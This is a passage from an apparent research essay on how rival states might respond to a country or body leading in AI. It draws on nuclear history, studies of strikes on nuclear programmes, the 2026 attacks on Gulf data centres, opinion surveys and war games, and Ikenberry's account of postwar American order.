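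The plan's American sponsorship mattered in a less direct way. Stalin wanted the bomb partly to counter American power, and the two governments were already quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each enough to make the plan fail. In their view, international control would have required very different circumstances, such as less conflict of interest in Europe and Asia, equal military power on both sides, or a Soviet Union willing to be a junior partner. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. If so, the rival's identity mattered as much as the leading power's.

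The Soviet Union did not believe the proposed authority was neutral, so its refusal did not test the prediction that rivals would tolerate a neutral body. Stalin might well have refused even an authority he considered neutral. The episode does show that international staff and a UN charter are not enough to make a body seem neutral. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have drawn from nuclear history, reports one group's conclusion that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The Soviets did argue this, but the archives suggest that it was not the deciding reason.

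The prediction that rivals would resist a national leader is a little more accurate. The Soviet Union resisted with great effort, but Britain also resisted, more mildly, even though it had little to fear from Washington.

Some researchers now want to revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the analogy is poor in several respects, two of which make the Soviet objections more relevant. Checking a country's AI work would probably be harder than checking its uranium, so inspectors might have to see more. And a country that can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons gains little from having more of them, whereas AI has no obvious point at which a country that is behind can stop worrying. But today's great powers know more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and their interests are less directly opposed.

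## Why some new nuclear powers were attacked and others accepted

The Soviet Union and Britain both built atomic bombs after the United States did, but only the Soviet bomb frightened Washington. In *Constructing International Politics* (1995), Alexander Wendt argued that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because the British are its friends and the North Koreans are not. Wendt is a constructivist, meaning he thinks shared beliefs shape what states want and fear. He concluded that material capabilities by themselves explain nothing.

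In a reply to John Mearsheimer, Wendt accepted the premise that states' intentions are uncertain. But he wrote that he could not be certain of walking safely to class either, and that an attack that is possible may still be very unlikely.

The comparison between British and North Korean weapons is better treated as a hypothesis than as evidence. It concerns how threatened Americans feel, which does not determine what their government does. Washington seriously considered attacking North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994, 12 years before the first North Korean test, but it has not attacked since North Korea got the bomb. North Korea's few weapons probably help explain this, so capabilities matter at least a little. Britain and North Korea also differ in their alliances, their type of government and their past conflict with the United States, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences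 matters. Better evidence comes from governments that faced similar programmes in different countries, or the same programme before and after they fell out with the country running it.

### Britain, France and China, seen from Washington

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann calls an American attack on British nuclear facilities in the early 1950s unthinkable. Still, Washington was not eager to help Britain. Congress cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946, and the two governments fully restored it only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

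Washington liked the French bomb, first tested in 1960, much less. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, said in a 1962 speech that small independent nuclear forces were dangerous and expensive. In the mid-1960s the American government blocked the sale of powerful computers that French bomb designers wanted, and France, partly in response, launched a state programme to build its own. So an ally can face economic denial too, but there is no sign that anyone in Washington proposed bombing the French programme.

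China's programme was only a few years behind, and the Kennedy administration considered attacking it. According to Fuhrmann, the options included sabotage by agents from Taiwan and tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 Kennedy asked Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or tolerate American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, write that Kennedy worried that China's regime type and ideological fervour would make it more aggressive once it had the bomb.

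In September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on its nuclear sites. A State Department study had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks, and that a strike would delay China's program by only a few years. The advisers also agreed that if the United States was already fighting China for another reason, it should look closely at hitting the sites. Their view of China's government had not softened, but they thought that the bomb mattered less than Kennedy had feared and that attacking in peacetime was too risky.

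Washington therefore chose which programme to consider attacking based on its view of the owner, but held back because of the expected costs and gains. An attack on France would have wrecked NATO, the Western military alliance, but that cost existed only because France was an ally, so it does not weaken Wendt's argument. A stronger objection is that French bombs were aimed at the Soviet Union and therefore added somewhat to American security. China, by contrast, had fought American troops in Korea a decade earlier and claimed Taiwan, which Washington protected.

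### When relations changed and the programme stayed the same

The Soviet Union helped China work towards a nuclear bomb in the late 1950s. It then quarrelled with Beijing, broke a promise to supply a sample weapon and withdrew its experts. In 1969 the two armies fought on the border, and that August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear facilities. In September a Soviet journalist with links to the KGB hinted in a London newspaper that such an attack might come without warning.

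Fuhrmann counts this as a case in which Moscow seriously considered a strike. Michael Gerson found no evidence that it ever seriously considered a nuclear one, and its hints may have been meant to push China into negotiating. China agreed to border talks that October. Either way, the Soviet Union went from helping China's nuclear programme to threatening it. Regime type cannot explain the change, since China remained a communist dictatorship throughout. Nor had China become a safer target, since it had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967. The quarrel between the two countries can explain the change, although China's growing power made the quarrel matter more.

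Iran similarly changed its mind about attacking Iraq's Osirak reactor. Israel suggested joint strikes on Iraqi nuclear facilities in 1977, but Iran was not interested. In September 1980 Iraq invaded Iran, and days later Iranian aircraft bombed the reactor, doing only minor damage. Here too, attacking had become less risky, because Iran was already at war and did not need to fear that an air raid would start one.

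### West Germany and the Multilateral Force

Moscow's treatment of West Germany shows a rival reacting to the particular country it thought was behind a joint project. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but its leaders wanted some share in NATO's nuclear weapons. In 1960 the United States began proposing a Multilateral Force. By 1963 the plan was for 25 ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles, with crews from several NATO countries, and no missile could be fired without American consent. American officials presented the force partly as a way to keep West Germany from wanting a bomb of its own.

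The Soviet Union saw NATO's proposed Multilateral Force as a way to give West Germany access to nuclear weapons under the alliance's name. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and killed tens of millions of its people. The American veto did not reassure Moscow. Some American officials had suggested that Washington might reconsider the veto if Western Europe united, so the Soviet government had some reason to expect German influence to grow. West Germany and the United States were also going to pay most of the cost.

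The Soviet response to NATO's proposed Multilateral Force is hard to explain by power alone. The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe and hundreds of missiles on submarines, so 200 more missiles under an American veto would have added little. Moscow also accepted British and French weapons that London and Paris could fire without asking anyone. Its complaints may have had a second purpose, because the force divided NATO and the Soviet Union lost nothing by criticizing it. But when Washington dropped the project after 1964, it removed an obstacle to agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 1968 treaty forbids nuclear states to transfer weapons, or control over them, to anyone, including a group of allies.

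The Soviet government judged a shared body by the member it feared most, as it had with the Baruch Plan, but this time that member was not the strongest.

### Fuhrmann and Kreps's study

These comparisons cover only a few cases, which could have been picked to suit an argument. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities, in war or in peace, or seriously considered an attack but did not carry it out. It tests what made each outcome more likely.

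The cases counted as serious consideration of an attack vary widely in intent. Fuhrmann describes how India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant and called it off at the last minute, while the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant and got no encouragement. The count also depends on what governments have revealed, so it may miss some deliberations in closed states. Historians know a great deal about Kennedy's discussions but little about what Soviet or Chinese leaders said in private.

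Past violent conflict between the two states made an attack much more likely. The estimated effect was nearly three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A team that reran the calculation in 2020 from the original data got the same figure, which rules out an arithmetic error but not poor classification of the cases. States were also more likely to target highly autocratic governments and those whose foreign policy interests differed from their own.

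Fuhrmann explains that a government that has fought a war fears its old enemy would use the bomb to settle the dispute that caused the war. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 after fighting Iraqi forces in several wars. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said the country would otherwise have faced another Holocaust. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear facilities, although Algeria may have wanted a bomb and was among the last governments to consider normal relations with Israel. The two countries had not fought a major war.

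The finding about regime type needs caution when applied to an AI leader. According to Fuhrmann, every country without nuclear weapons that suffered a strike on its nuclear facilities was undemocratic. But Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian installations in 1984, even though Israel and India were democracies. Most of the countries able to carry out such strikes have been democracies that feared autocracies, which may explain part of the pattern. American democracy might therefore reassure Britain about a US lead in AI but do very little to reassure China.

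### The case that attackers choose cheap targets

Attackers may simply strike where they can succeed and where the victim cannot hit back hard. When Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, each country had one facility whose loss would set back its whole programme, and neither had a nuclear weapon or an ally ready to fight for it. The United States did not attack China or North Korea, partly because it expected heavy military losses. India considered attacking Pakistan's nuclear facilities but feared international condemnation as well as war. In 2007 President George W. Bush declined an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected a severe political reaction, although the raid would have been easy.

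*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains how war can start when states cannot see what others are building. Debs and Monteiro point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in weapons, whereas earlier theorists had mostly treated such shifts as something that happens to states, like economic growth. If rivals can see the investment, they can threaten war as soon as it begins, so the state does not invest and peace holds. If a state can invest in secret, it may be tempted to present its rivals with a finished weapon. Because the rivals know this, they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is building one.

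When a state expects to lose little by attacking, even weak suspicion of a secret nuclear programme can be enough to prompt an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a state would lose 12 units if a hostile country got the bomb, and 4 units by launching an attack certain to prevent it. The state gains from attacking if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that a secret programme exists. If it would lose only 1 unit by attacking, any chance above one in 12 is enough, and most countries attacked at that threshold would have no programme. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that had largely ceased to exist.

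Identity still matters in this account. When evidence is thin, a government's suspicion comes largely from what it already believes about the other side. How much it expects to lose also depends on which state would have the bomb.

The 2009 version of Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of condemnation deterred states from attacking nuclear programmes, and that states accepted serious consequences when they felt threatened enough. This is evidence against the explanation that states attack when they expect the consequences to be small. But it is hard to reconcile with the decisions about China, North Korea and Pakistan, where officials worried about both retaliation and condemnation. One possible reason is that the study covers programmes in states without nuclear weapons, so it leaves out the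 targets that are most dangerous to attack. Its result may hold for retaliation by a country like Iraq but not for retaliation by a country like China today.

### Which cases separate the two explanations

The cases do not divide evenly between the two explanations in the table. "Hostility" is the view that other states respond mainly to who owns the weapons, and "cost" is the view that attackers choose targets they can strike with little loss to themselves.

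| Programme and the state facing it | Relations | Difficulty of attack | Response | What the case favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, facing the US, 1960s | Allies | Low militarily, ruinous politically | Denial of computers | Hostility |
| China, facing the US, 1963–64 | Recent war | Risk of a wider war | Plans, then restraint | Hostility for the plans, cost for the restraint |
| China, facing the Soviet Union, 1969 | Former allies, border fighting | Rising, since China had bombs | Threats | Hostility |
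| Pakistan, facing India, 1980s | Three wars | Risk of another | An approved plan, then restraint | Cost for the restraint |
| Iraq, facing Israel, 1981 | Several wars | Low, with one key reactor | Attack | Neither, since both predict it |
| Algeria, facing Israel | Cool, no major war | Distant, but few sites | None | Hostility, weakly |
| Iran, facing Israel and the US, 2025 | Direct fighting since 2024 | High for buried sites, but weak air defences | Attack | Neither |

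The attacks on Iraq and Syria are the least useful for telling the explanations apart, because the targets were both hated and easy to attack. Cases where no attack happened are more informative. They suggest that hostility largely decides which programmes a government considers attacking, and that the difficulty and risks of attacking often decide whether it goes ahead. A government can consider an attack without having fought the target before, as Moscow did with South Africa.

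In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran less likely than the news coverage implied. Israel had carried out the only two peacetime strikes on nuclear programmes since 1941, both against countries it had repeatedly fought, but it had never been openly at war with Iran. Iran had also spread its programme over many sites and could rebuild. In 2024 Iran and Israel attacked each other's territory directly for the first time. Israel struck Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, the day after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found Iran in breach of its obligations. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June.

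The condition that Fuhrmann and Kreps had found missing was now present, which supports their theory. But Israeli raids in 2024 had damaged Iran's air defences, and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah had lost much of its strength, so an attack had also become less risky. Debs and Monteiro's account fits too. That March, American intelligence agencies had said that Iran was not building a weapon, though it was enriching uranium close to weapons grade. American estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years.

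War resumed in 2026, and American and Israeli strikes at the end of February killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Newsmax's *Iran Hits Amazon's Gulf Data Centers, Targeting US Tech* (2026). Killing a country's leader goes well beyond delaying a bomb, so the 2026 war is weaker evidence than the 2025 strikes of how states respond to a nuclear programme alone.

### What carries over to AI

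An AI lead is harder to detect than a reactor. Developers keep strong models in-house for months, and a data centre that trains a dangerous system may look much like one that serves banks. A government that cannot see a lead may do nothing about it, which could be the most common result. If it becomes alarmed, it will have to judge from little evidence, and in Debs and Monteiro's account that is when states attack on suspicion. A rival's prior opinion of the leader would then matter more than it did with nuclear programmes, where spies and aircraft could at least photograph the buildings.

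Destroying any one site would not stop an AI programme. Companies spread computing over many sites, and copies of a trained model and the researchers' knowledge can survive the loss of a building. So the chance that an attack works, s in the earlier formula, is low. The two countries most likely to lead in AI also have nuclear weapons, which none of the targets in Fuhrmann and Kreps's study had. The cost explanation therefore predicts fewer attacks on AI than on nuclear programmes, whoever leads.

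Sobek, Foster and Robison compared nuclear programmes across countries and found that the path to a bomb is often violent, because a programme gives others the opportunity and the incentive to settle disputes by force before it is complete. A successful test largely ends that period. AI has no equivalent of the test, so neither the leader nor its rivals would know when the leader had become safe from attack.

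Calling a site civilian is unlikely to protect it. France had supplied the Osirak reactor for peaceful purposes, and IAEA inspectors were monitoring it when Israel destroyed it. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions specifically restricts attacks on nuclear power stations, but no treaty does the same for data centres.

### The data centres struck in the Gulf in 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service reported disruption. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's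 *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because Amazon ran computing work for the American military there, and it did not cite AI as the reason. Amazon declined to comment. A contractor for the US Air Force told reporters that the military keeps classified work in facilities inside the United States, though some contractors' data might have been affected. TechRadar's *Iran state media claims strikes on AWS data centers were deliberate* quotes a similar statement from Iran's Fars news agency about the sites' support for enemy military and intelligence activity, which TechRadar could not verify. Whether or not these claims are true, Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun.

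Iran later threatened data centres, including one for AI, but the threats were not about an AI lead. In April the Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening Stargate, an AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the threat was conditional on American strikes on Iranian power plants and extended to companies in the region with American shareholders. On 30 November, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reported that Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's security chief, had threatened data centres in the region if the United States attacked again. He spoke of causing the "greatest economic crisis of the century". His aim was to make Americans poorer, and he did not claim that the sites would give Washington a dangerous technological advantage.

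The owner's nationality still mattered. Iran struck buildings in the UAE and Bahrain because an American company ran them, much as Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as American power. Reach also mattered, since Iran could hit the Gulf far more easily than Virginia. The attacks fit both explanations and are weak evidence of whether a rival would start a war to stop an AI programme. They show that a state already at war may see AI infrastructure as an attractive target, as Johnson's advisers saw China's nuclear sites in 1964.

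Amazon's sites in the two countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reported that the UAE had decided to replace its single ten-square-mile AI campus near Abu Dhabi with a network of smaller, hardened sites. Attacks can have a comparable effect on nuclear programmes, halting them for a time but also driving them underground, according to Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. Scattered, hardened data centres would be harder to destroy but also harder for outsiders to watch, which would give rivals more reason to act on suspicion.

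## Surveys and war games that vary or simulate the leader

In real cases, a leader's identity never changes while its power and the losses an attacker would suffer stay the same. In a survey, researchers can change the identity alone. They describe an imaginary country, tell a random half of the respondents that it is a democracy and the rest that it is not, and compare how many in each group would attack it. Because the groups are random, any difference too large to be luck comes from the changed detail or from what people infer from it.

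### American and British voters

Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, placed experiments of this kind in opinion polls in the United States and Britain to explain why democracies almost never fight each other. Democracies do fight other states, so voters' dislike of the costs of war cannot alone explain this pattern. Tomz and Weeks therefore tested whether voters are especially reluctant to attack other democracies, using a scenario about a country on the verge of building nuclear weapons.

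Respondents were substantially less willing to support strikes against a democracy than against an otherwise identical autocracy, mainly because they found the democracy less threatening and thought attacking it was less moral. Their expectations of cost or failure explained little of the difference.

In the earlier formula, a weaker sense of threat lowers p, which is how likely the rival thinks the leader is to use its advantage against it. Rosato argues that democracy is a poor guide to a state's intentions, but these respondents relied on it anyway, and a rival acts on what it believes. The formula leaves out morality, but a person can think a country is dangerous and still consider it wrong to bomb it. If officials think this way too, an AI leader they regard as legitimate would have some protection even when they fear it.

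### The Chinese public

We can infer little from American and British attitudes about how China would respond to an American lead. In *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Bell and Quek (2018) put a similar scenario to a large sample of Chinese adults. In it, a country would have its first nuclear bomb within six months and could then attack anyone, including China. It had refused all requests to stop its nuclear programme, and its motives were unclear. Bell and Quek randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, had signed a military alliance with China and traded heavily with China. They asked respondents whether they favoured China joining an attack on the country's nuclear sites.

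Overall, 32.9 per cent favoured attacking a democracy and 38.8 per cent a non-democracy. Alliance had a similar effect, with 33.3 per cent in favour of attacking an ally and 38.5 per cent a non-ally. Trade changed support by only half a percentage point. The table combines regime type and alliance.

| Percentage favouring an attack | Democracy | Not a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ally of China | 30.7 | 35.8 |
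| Not an ally of China | 35.1 | 41.9 |

Support for an attack differed by about 11 points between the friendliest and least friendly versions of the country. The country's identity clearly mattered, but most of the support did not depend on it. Nearly a third of respondents would have attacked even a democratic ally, and fewer than half favoured attacking a country that was neither democratic nor an ally.

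The effect of democracy was 17 points among people with advanced degrees and 12 among those over 45. Officials tend to be older and better educated than the public, so democracy might matter more to officials. But few respondents had advanced degrees, so the 17-point figure is imprecise. Among people who had been abroad in the past year, the effect was only about one point.

The scenario also made the survey more likely to find that identity matters. In every version, the country's conventional forces were half as strong as China's, and an attack could prevent it from making any nuclear weapons. In the formula's terms, C was fairly low and s was high, so beliefs about the country could change the answer. A Chinese official considering an attack on American data centres would face a stronger, nuclear-armed country and a poor chance of stopping its AI programme. Half the respondents were also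 told that the country showed every sign of remaining a democracy. No real government can give its rivals that assurance, which is why Patell and Guest worry about type shift.

### Weaker results in China, and the effect of UN approval

Another team ran a comparable experiment with online panels in Brazil and China in 2013 and repeated it in China in 2015. It asked participants whether an unnamed "Country A" should attack a neighbour that was close to having a nuclear bomb. When the neighbour was a democracy, support for an attack was almost 8 points lower in Brazil but only about 3 points lower in both Chinese samples, and the Chinese reductions could be due to chance. These results may not contradict Bell and Quek's, because their estimate of a 5.9-point reduction falls within the 2015 sample's margin of error, which ran from a reduction of about 7 points to an increase of almost 2.

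This experiment also varied whether the United Nations had authorised the attack. Authorisation raised support by about 14 points in Brazil and by 8 and 12 points in the two Chinese samples, a larger effect than regime type had in either country. This result bears only indirectly on a neutral AI body, because the UN was approving an attack, not facing one. It suggests that people care whether an international institution approves the use of force. A rival would find it hard to get such approval for attacking a project run by many UN members. However, China has a veto in the Security Council, so Chinese respondents may have assumed that their government had agreed to the attack.

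### What people infer from a label

Changing one word in a survey may change several of a respondent's beliefs. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy argued in 2025 that when Americans hear "democracy" they picture a mostly white country, and that this explains much of their reluctance to attack democracies. If they are right, much of the effect these surveys measure is racial bias.

Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed the data from Rathbun and his colleagues and disagreed that assumptions about race explained the effect of democracy. Rathbun and his colleagues had told one group of respondents only the country's regime type and another group both its regime type and its racial make-up. If assumptions about race explained the effect, it should have shrunk in the second group, who had no need to guess the country's racial make-up, but it barely changed.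 Respondents in the second group were also not significantly more willing to attack a mostly non-white country than a mostly white one.

Tomz and Weeks were defending their own finding, and one of their results is less clear than the others. In a second, larger survey, the effect of democracy seemed weaker when respondents learned that the country was mostly non-white, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Race may therefore explain a little of the effect, but the evidence that it explains most of it is weak.

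People draw some inferences from a country's label. In an earlier survey by Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 16 per cent of respondents thought a country described as a democracy was likely to be mostly white, against 6 per cent for a non-democracy. When researchers asked people to describe the country in their own words, nobody mentioned skin colour. The problem would be worse for AI leaders, since people associate far more with "American" and "Chinese" than with "democracy". Someone told that a leader is American may also assume that it has more computing power, military bases and allies, and so may be reacting to the leader's power rather than to who it is.

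### From public opinion to government decisions

The surveys ask people about a strike they will never have to order. Tomz and Weeks report that later studies in many countries have consistently found the same reluctance to attack democracies, so the pattern is probably real, but its implications for how governments behave are less clear. If the Chinese public is as reluctant to attack democracies as Western publics are, as Bell and Quek's result suggests, public opinion alone cannot explain why democracies fight non-democracies but not each other. *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* concludes that scholars need to rethink how public opinion produces the democratic peace.

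Autocrats may be able to ignore the public, or officials in every country may share some of the public's attitudes but also know the likely harms of acting on them. Johnson's advisers decided against attacking China's nuclear sites in 1964, although their opinion of its government had not improved. A survey cannot reproduce such a decision because respondents do not face retaliation. Chinese respondents may also answer political questions cautiously.

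### Games about an AI race

In war games, players act as governments or companies, which brings them closer to the pressures of a real decision. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on a number of sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI.

War games in which one team takes the lead during play are a poor test of whether the leader's identity matters, because the other teams may also be reacting to how the leader has behaved. If they attack it, they might be responding to its capability, its nationality or a promise it broke earlier in the game.

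Players also know that nobody will die, and attacking may be more fun than losing quietly. Both probably make conflict more common than it would be in reality. The game's organisers want to raise awareness of the risks of AI, and players may be influenced by guessing what sort of ending the organisers expect. Money is a smaller concern, because about half the sessions were unpaid and facilitators often ran the paid ones without taking a fee.

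RAND, an American research organisation, ran a series of exercises called *Day After AGI*, in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the advice depended on how much time participants thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's normal procedures.

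The participants who expected a first-mover advantage were in effect assuming a high q, the chance that the leader would gain a decisive advantage, and their advice moved in the direction the formula predicts. But these beliefs were not randomly assigned, and participants who were already more hawkish may have been more inclined to expect AGI to reward whoever moved first. The exercises also show how much the response can depend on a definition, since two officials looking at the same system could disagree about whether it called for an emergency response.

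### What an AI experiment should vary

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes an argument and reports no data, but it identifies several factors that an experiment should control. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Under these assumptions, a state racing to build it would run a serious risk of war unless its adversaries did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or believed they could win the race themselves. The last condition may hold today. Chris McGuire said China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

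The leader's regime type plays no part in this argument, but whether other countries are its adversaries or allies does. Katzke and Futerman expect China and Russia to see an American project as a threat to their existence because it could make their nuclear deterrents useless. It could do the same to the British and French deterrents, but Katzke and Futerman treat America's allies as likely partners in the project. An experiment could test whether people in allied countries are less alarmed than people in adversary countries, and whether they would remain so if the expected American advantage grew.

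A direct test of whether rivals would accept some AI leaders and resist others would need to vary who the leader is separately from how powerful it is. The table shows one possible design.

| What to vary | Possible versions | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | American government, Chinese government, American company, body run by many states | Whether identity matters at all |
| Make-up of the joint body | Equal contributions, or most staff, money and data centres from one country | Whether a neutral charter is enough |
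| Size of the lead | Rivals will catch up in a year, or probably never | Whether a large enough lead makes every leader frightening |
| Cost of opposing it | Little retaliation, or possible nuclear war | Whether people accept the leader or only acquiesce |

Respondents should choose from the full range of responses, including counter-racing, refusing to join the leader's treaties and covert sabotage, because asking only about air strikes would miss most of what rivals are likely to do. They should also estimate p, the probability that the leader would use its advantage against them. If people chose a harsher response to a Chinese leader than to an American one but gave the same p for both, something other than how they expected the leader to behave would explain the difference.

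The method that Rathbun and his colleagues used for race could help to separate reactions to a leader's identity from reactions to its power. One group of respondents would learn only who the leader was. Another would also learn how much computing power it had, how many allies it had and how quickly its AI systems were improving, with the same figures for every leader. If reactions to different leaders varied less in the second group, the first group had partly been reacting to power it assumed the leader had.

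If the true difference between two leaders were the same as in Bell and Quek's study (32.9 against 38.8 per cent), such a survey would need about 1,030 people per leader, by the standard formula, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance. Testing whether that difference disappears when opposition has serious drawbacks would take about 2,060 people for each of four combinations, or more than 8,000 in total, even with only two leaders.

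A war game with 20 sessions for each leader could reliably detect only a difference of around 40 percentage points in how often players attacked. It could still reveal how players reason, for instance whether they ask who runs a joint laboratory or how many chips it has, but it could hardly measure a modest effect of the leader's identity. A survey of 100 officials, 50 for each leader, would do only a little better, detecting differences of about 27 percentage points.

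Such a survey would be most useful in China, but also hardest to run there. An earlier survey in Brazil and China used unnamed countries, partly because Chinese rules restrict questions about the country's security policy. That would not work here, because respondents need to know that the leader is American. Researchers could more easily ask people in India, Brazil or France about both an American and a Chinese leader. Their answers would show whether outsiders distinguish between the two, but not how Beijing would treat Washington.

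## Why allies accepted American primacy after 1945, and the Soviet Union did not

After the Second World War, governments had to judge a real leading power, whereas survey respondents judge an imaginary country from a few sentences. The United States had the atomic bomb, the largest economy, and armies in Europe and Asia. Most of the other industrial democracies allied with it and remained allies, while the Soviet Union built its own bloc. The best-known explanation of why the democracies accepted American leadership is that American power came with institutions that limited it.

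### The trade between a strong state and weaker ones

In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry (1998) asked why American alliances had outlived the Soviet threat. He credited American restraint and institutions that bound the United States as well as its allies. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) developed this explanation into a general theory of what winners do after major wars.

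The winner of a major war suddenly has far more power than anyone else. It can dominate the others, go home and abandon them, or use its position to build a lasting order. A far-sighted winner should prefer to build that order, because its lead will shrink and the rules it writes at its peak may still serve it afterwards.

Weaker states fear that the winner of a war will dominate or abandon them. In 1945 the Western Europeans had reason to fear both, since the Americans might stay and give orders or leave them alone with the Soviet Union. Weaker states that expect the leader to decline also have a reason to hold out, because they may get better terms later.

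The leader therefore offers to limit how it uses its power and give up some immediate gains if the others commit themselves to the rules while it is still strong. Ikenberry compares the resulting order to a constitution. A party that loses an election under a working constitution can accept defeat because its losses are limited and it may win next time. An international order resembles a constitution to the extent that a state with an advantage cannot make that advantage permanent. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage would face almost no such limit.

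He expects this trade to work best among democracies, which can make more convincing commitments, and when the gap in power is wide, because the leader then has more to offer and the others have more to fear. Balance-of-power theory suggests the opposite about the gap.

The historical cases fit Ikenberry's theory unevenly. After 1815 a proposed general security guarantee failed, mainly because the states involved could not make binding commitments. Tsar Alexander of Russia, for example, ran a highly personal and eccentric foreign policy. In 1919 the Europeans wanted an American promise to protect them, and Ikenberry thinks a deal was within reach but Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness helped to prevent it. Because only the settlement after 1945 comes close to the model, and the failure in 1919 is explained partly by Wilson's personality, the theory depends heavily on how one reads the decades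 after 1945.

### Bretton Woods, the Marshall Plan and NATO

In Ikenberry's account, three things limited American power. The United States joined institutions that bound it as well as its allies. Its open political system gave allied governments a voice, because they could see decisions coming and argue against them. The institutions were also what political scientists call sticky: leaving them became harder over time, as armies, ministries and companies organized themselves around the rules.

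The Bretton Woods conference of 1944 created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The United States had about a third of the Fund's votes, so it kept much of its influence. But it also promised to give foreign governments gold for their dollars at a fixed price, which gave them some power over it. Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, recall that France tried to undermine the system by buying large amounts of gold from the US Treasury. The promise constrained the United States until keeping it became expensive, and in August 1971 President Nixon ended it without consulting the allies. They complained but stayed in the Fund.

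Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952. It asked the Europeans to draw up a joint recovery programme, which gave them a say in how the money was spent and tied them to one another as well as to the United States. Congress debated the funding in public, so the Europeans could also follow American doubts about the plan.

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 committed its 12 members to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, although each could decide what action to take. From 1951 an American general commanded an integrated allied force, and the United States would have found it harder to withdraw its troops from Europe than to break a written promise.

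In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a set of letters about Ikenberry's book, Robert Jervis, Nau and Schweller disagreed about how much such institutions achieve. Jervis gave the example of West Germany, which never built a nuclear bomb. In his view, NATO and its Nuclear Planning Group, where allies discuss nuclear policy, met many of the country's needs for security and status. The group began work soon after Washington dropped the Multilateral Force, which had alarmed Moscow.

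How each superpower treated members that wanted to leave its alliance is better evidence of what allies could expect than any charter. In 1966 France withdrew from NATO's integrated command and told American forces to leave its territory, and they did. In 1956 Hungary announced it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance, and the Soviet army overthrew its government within days. The cases are not perfectly matched, because France stayed in the treaty and did not border the United States. Still, allied governments knew that the French, unlike the Hungarians, could withdraw without being invaded.

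The allies also benefited from the arrangement. *Crisis of the Old Order*, a chapter of a later book by Ikenberry, describes American protection and open markets as services to other states, and notes that West Germany and Japan became the world's second- and third-largest economies. The allies may have accepted American primacy as much because of these gains as because of any limits on American power.

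### The Soviet threat, the invitation and the size of the gap

The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad called the American position in Western Europe an empire by invitation. Britain asked for a loan in 1945, and early in 1948 its foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, pressed Washington for the military commitment that became NATO. These requests support Ikenberry's point about the fear of abandonment, but they make American promises of restraint look less important, because a government that pleads with a great power to commit troops already fears abandonment more than domination.

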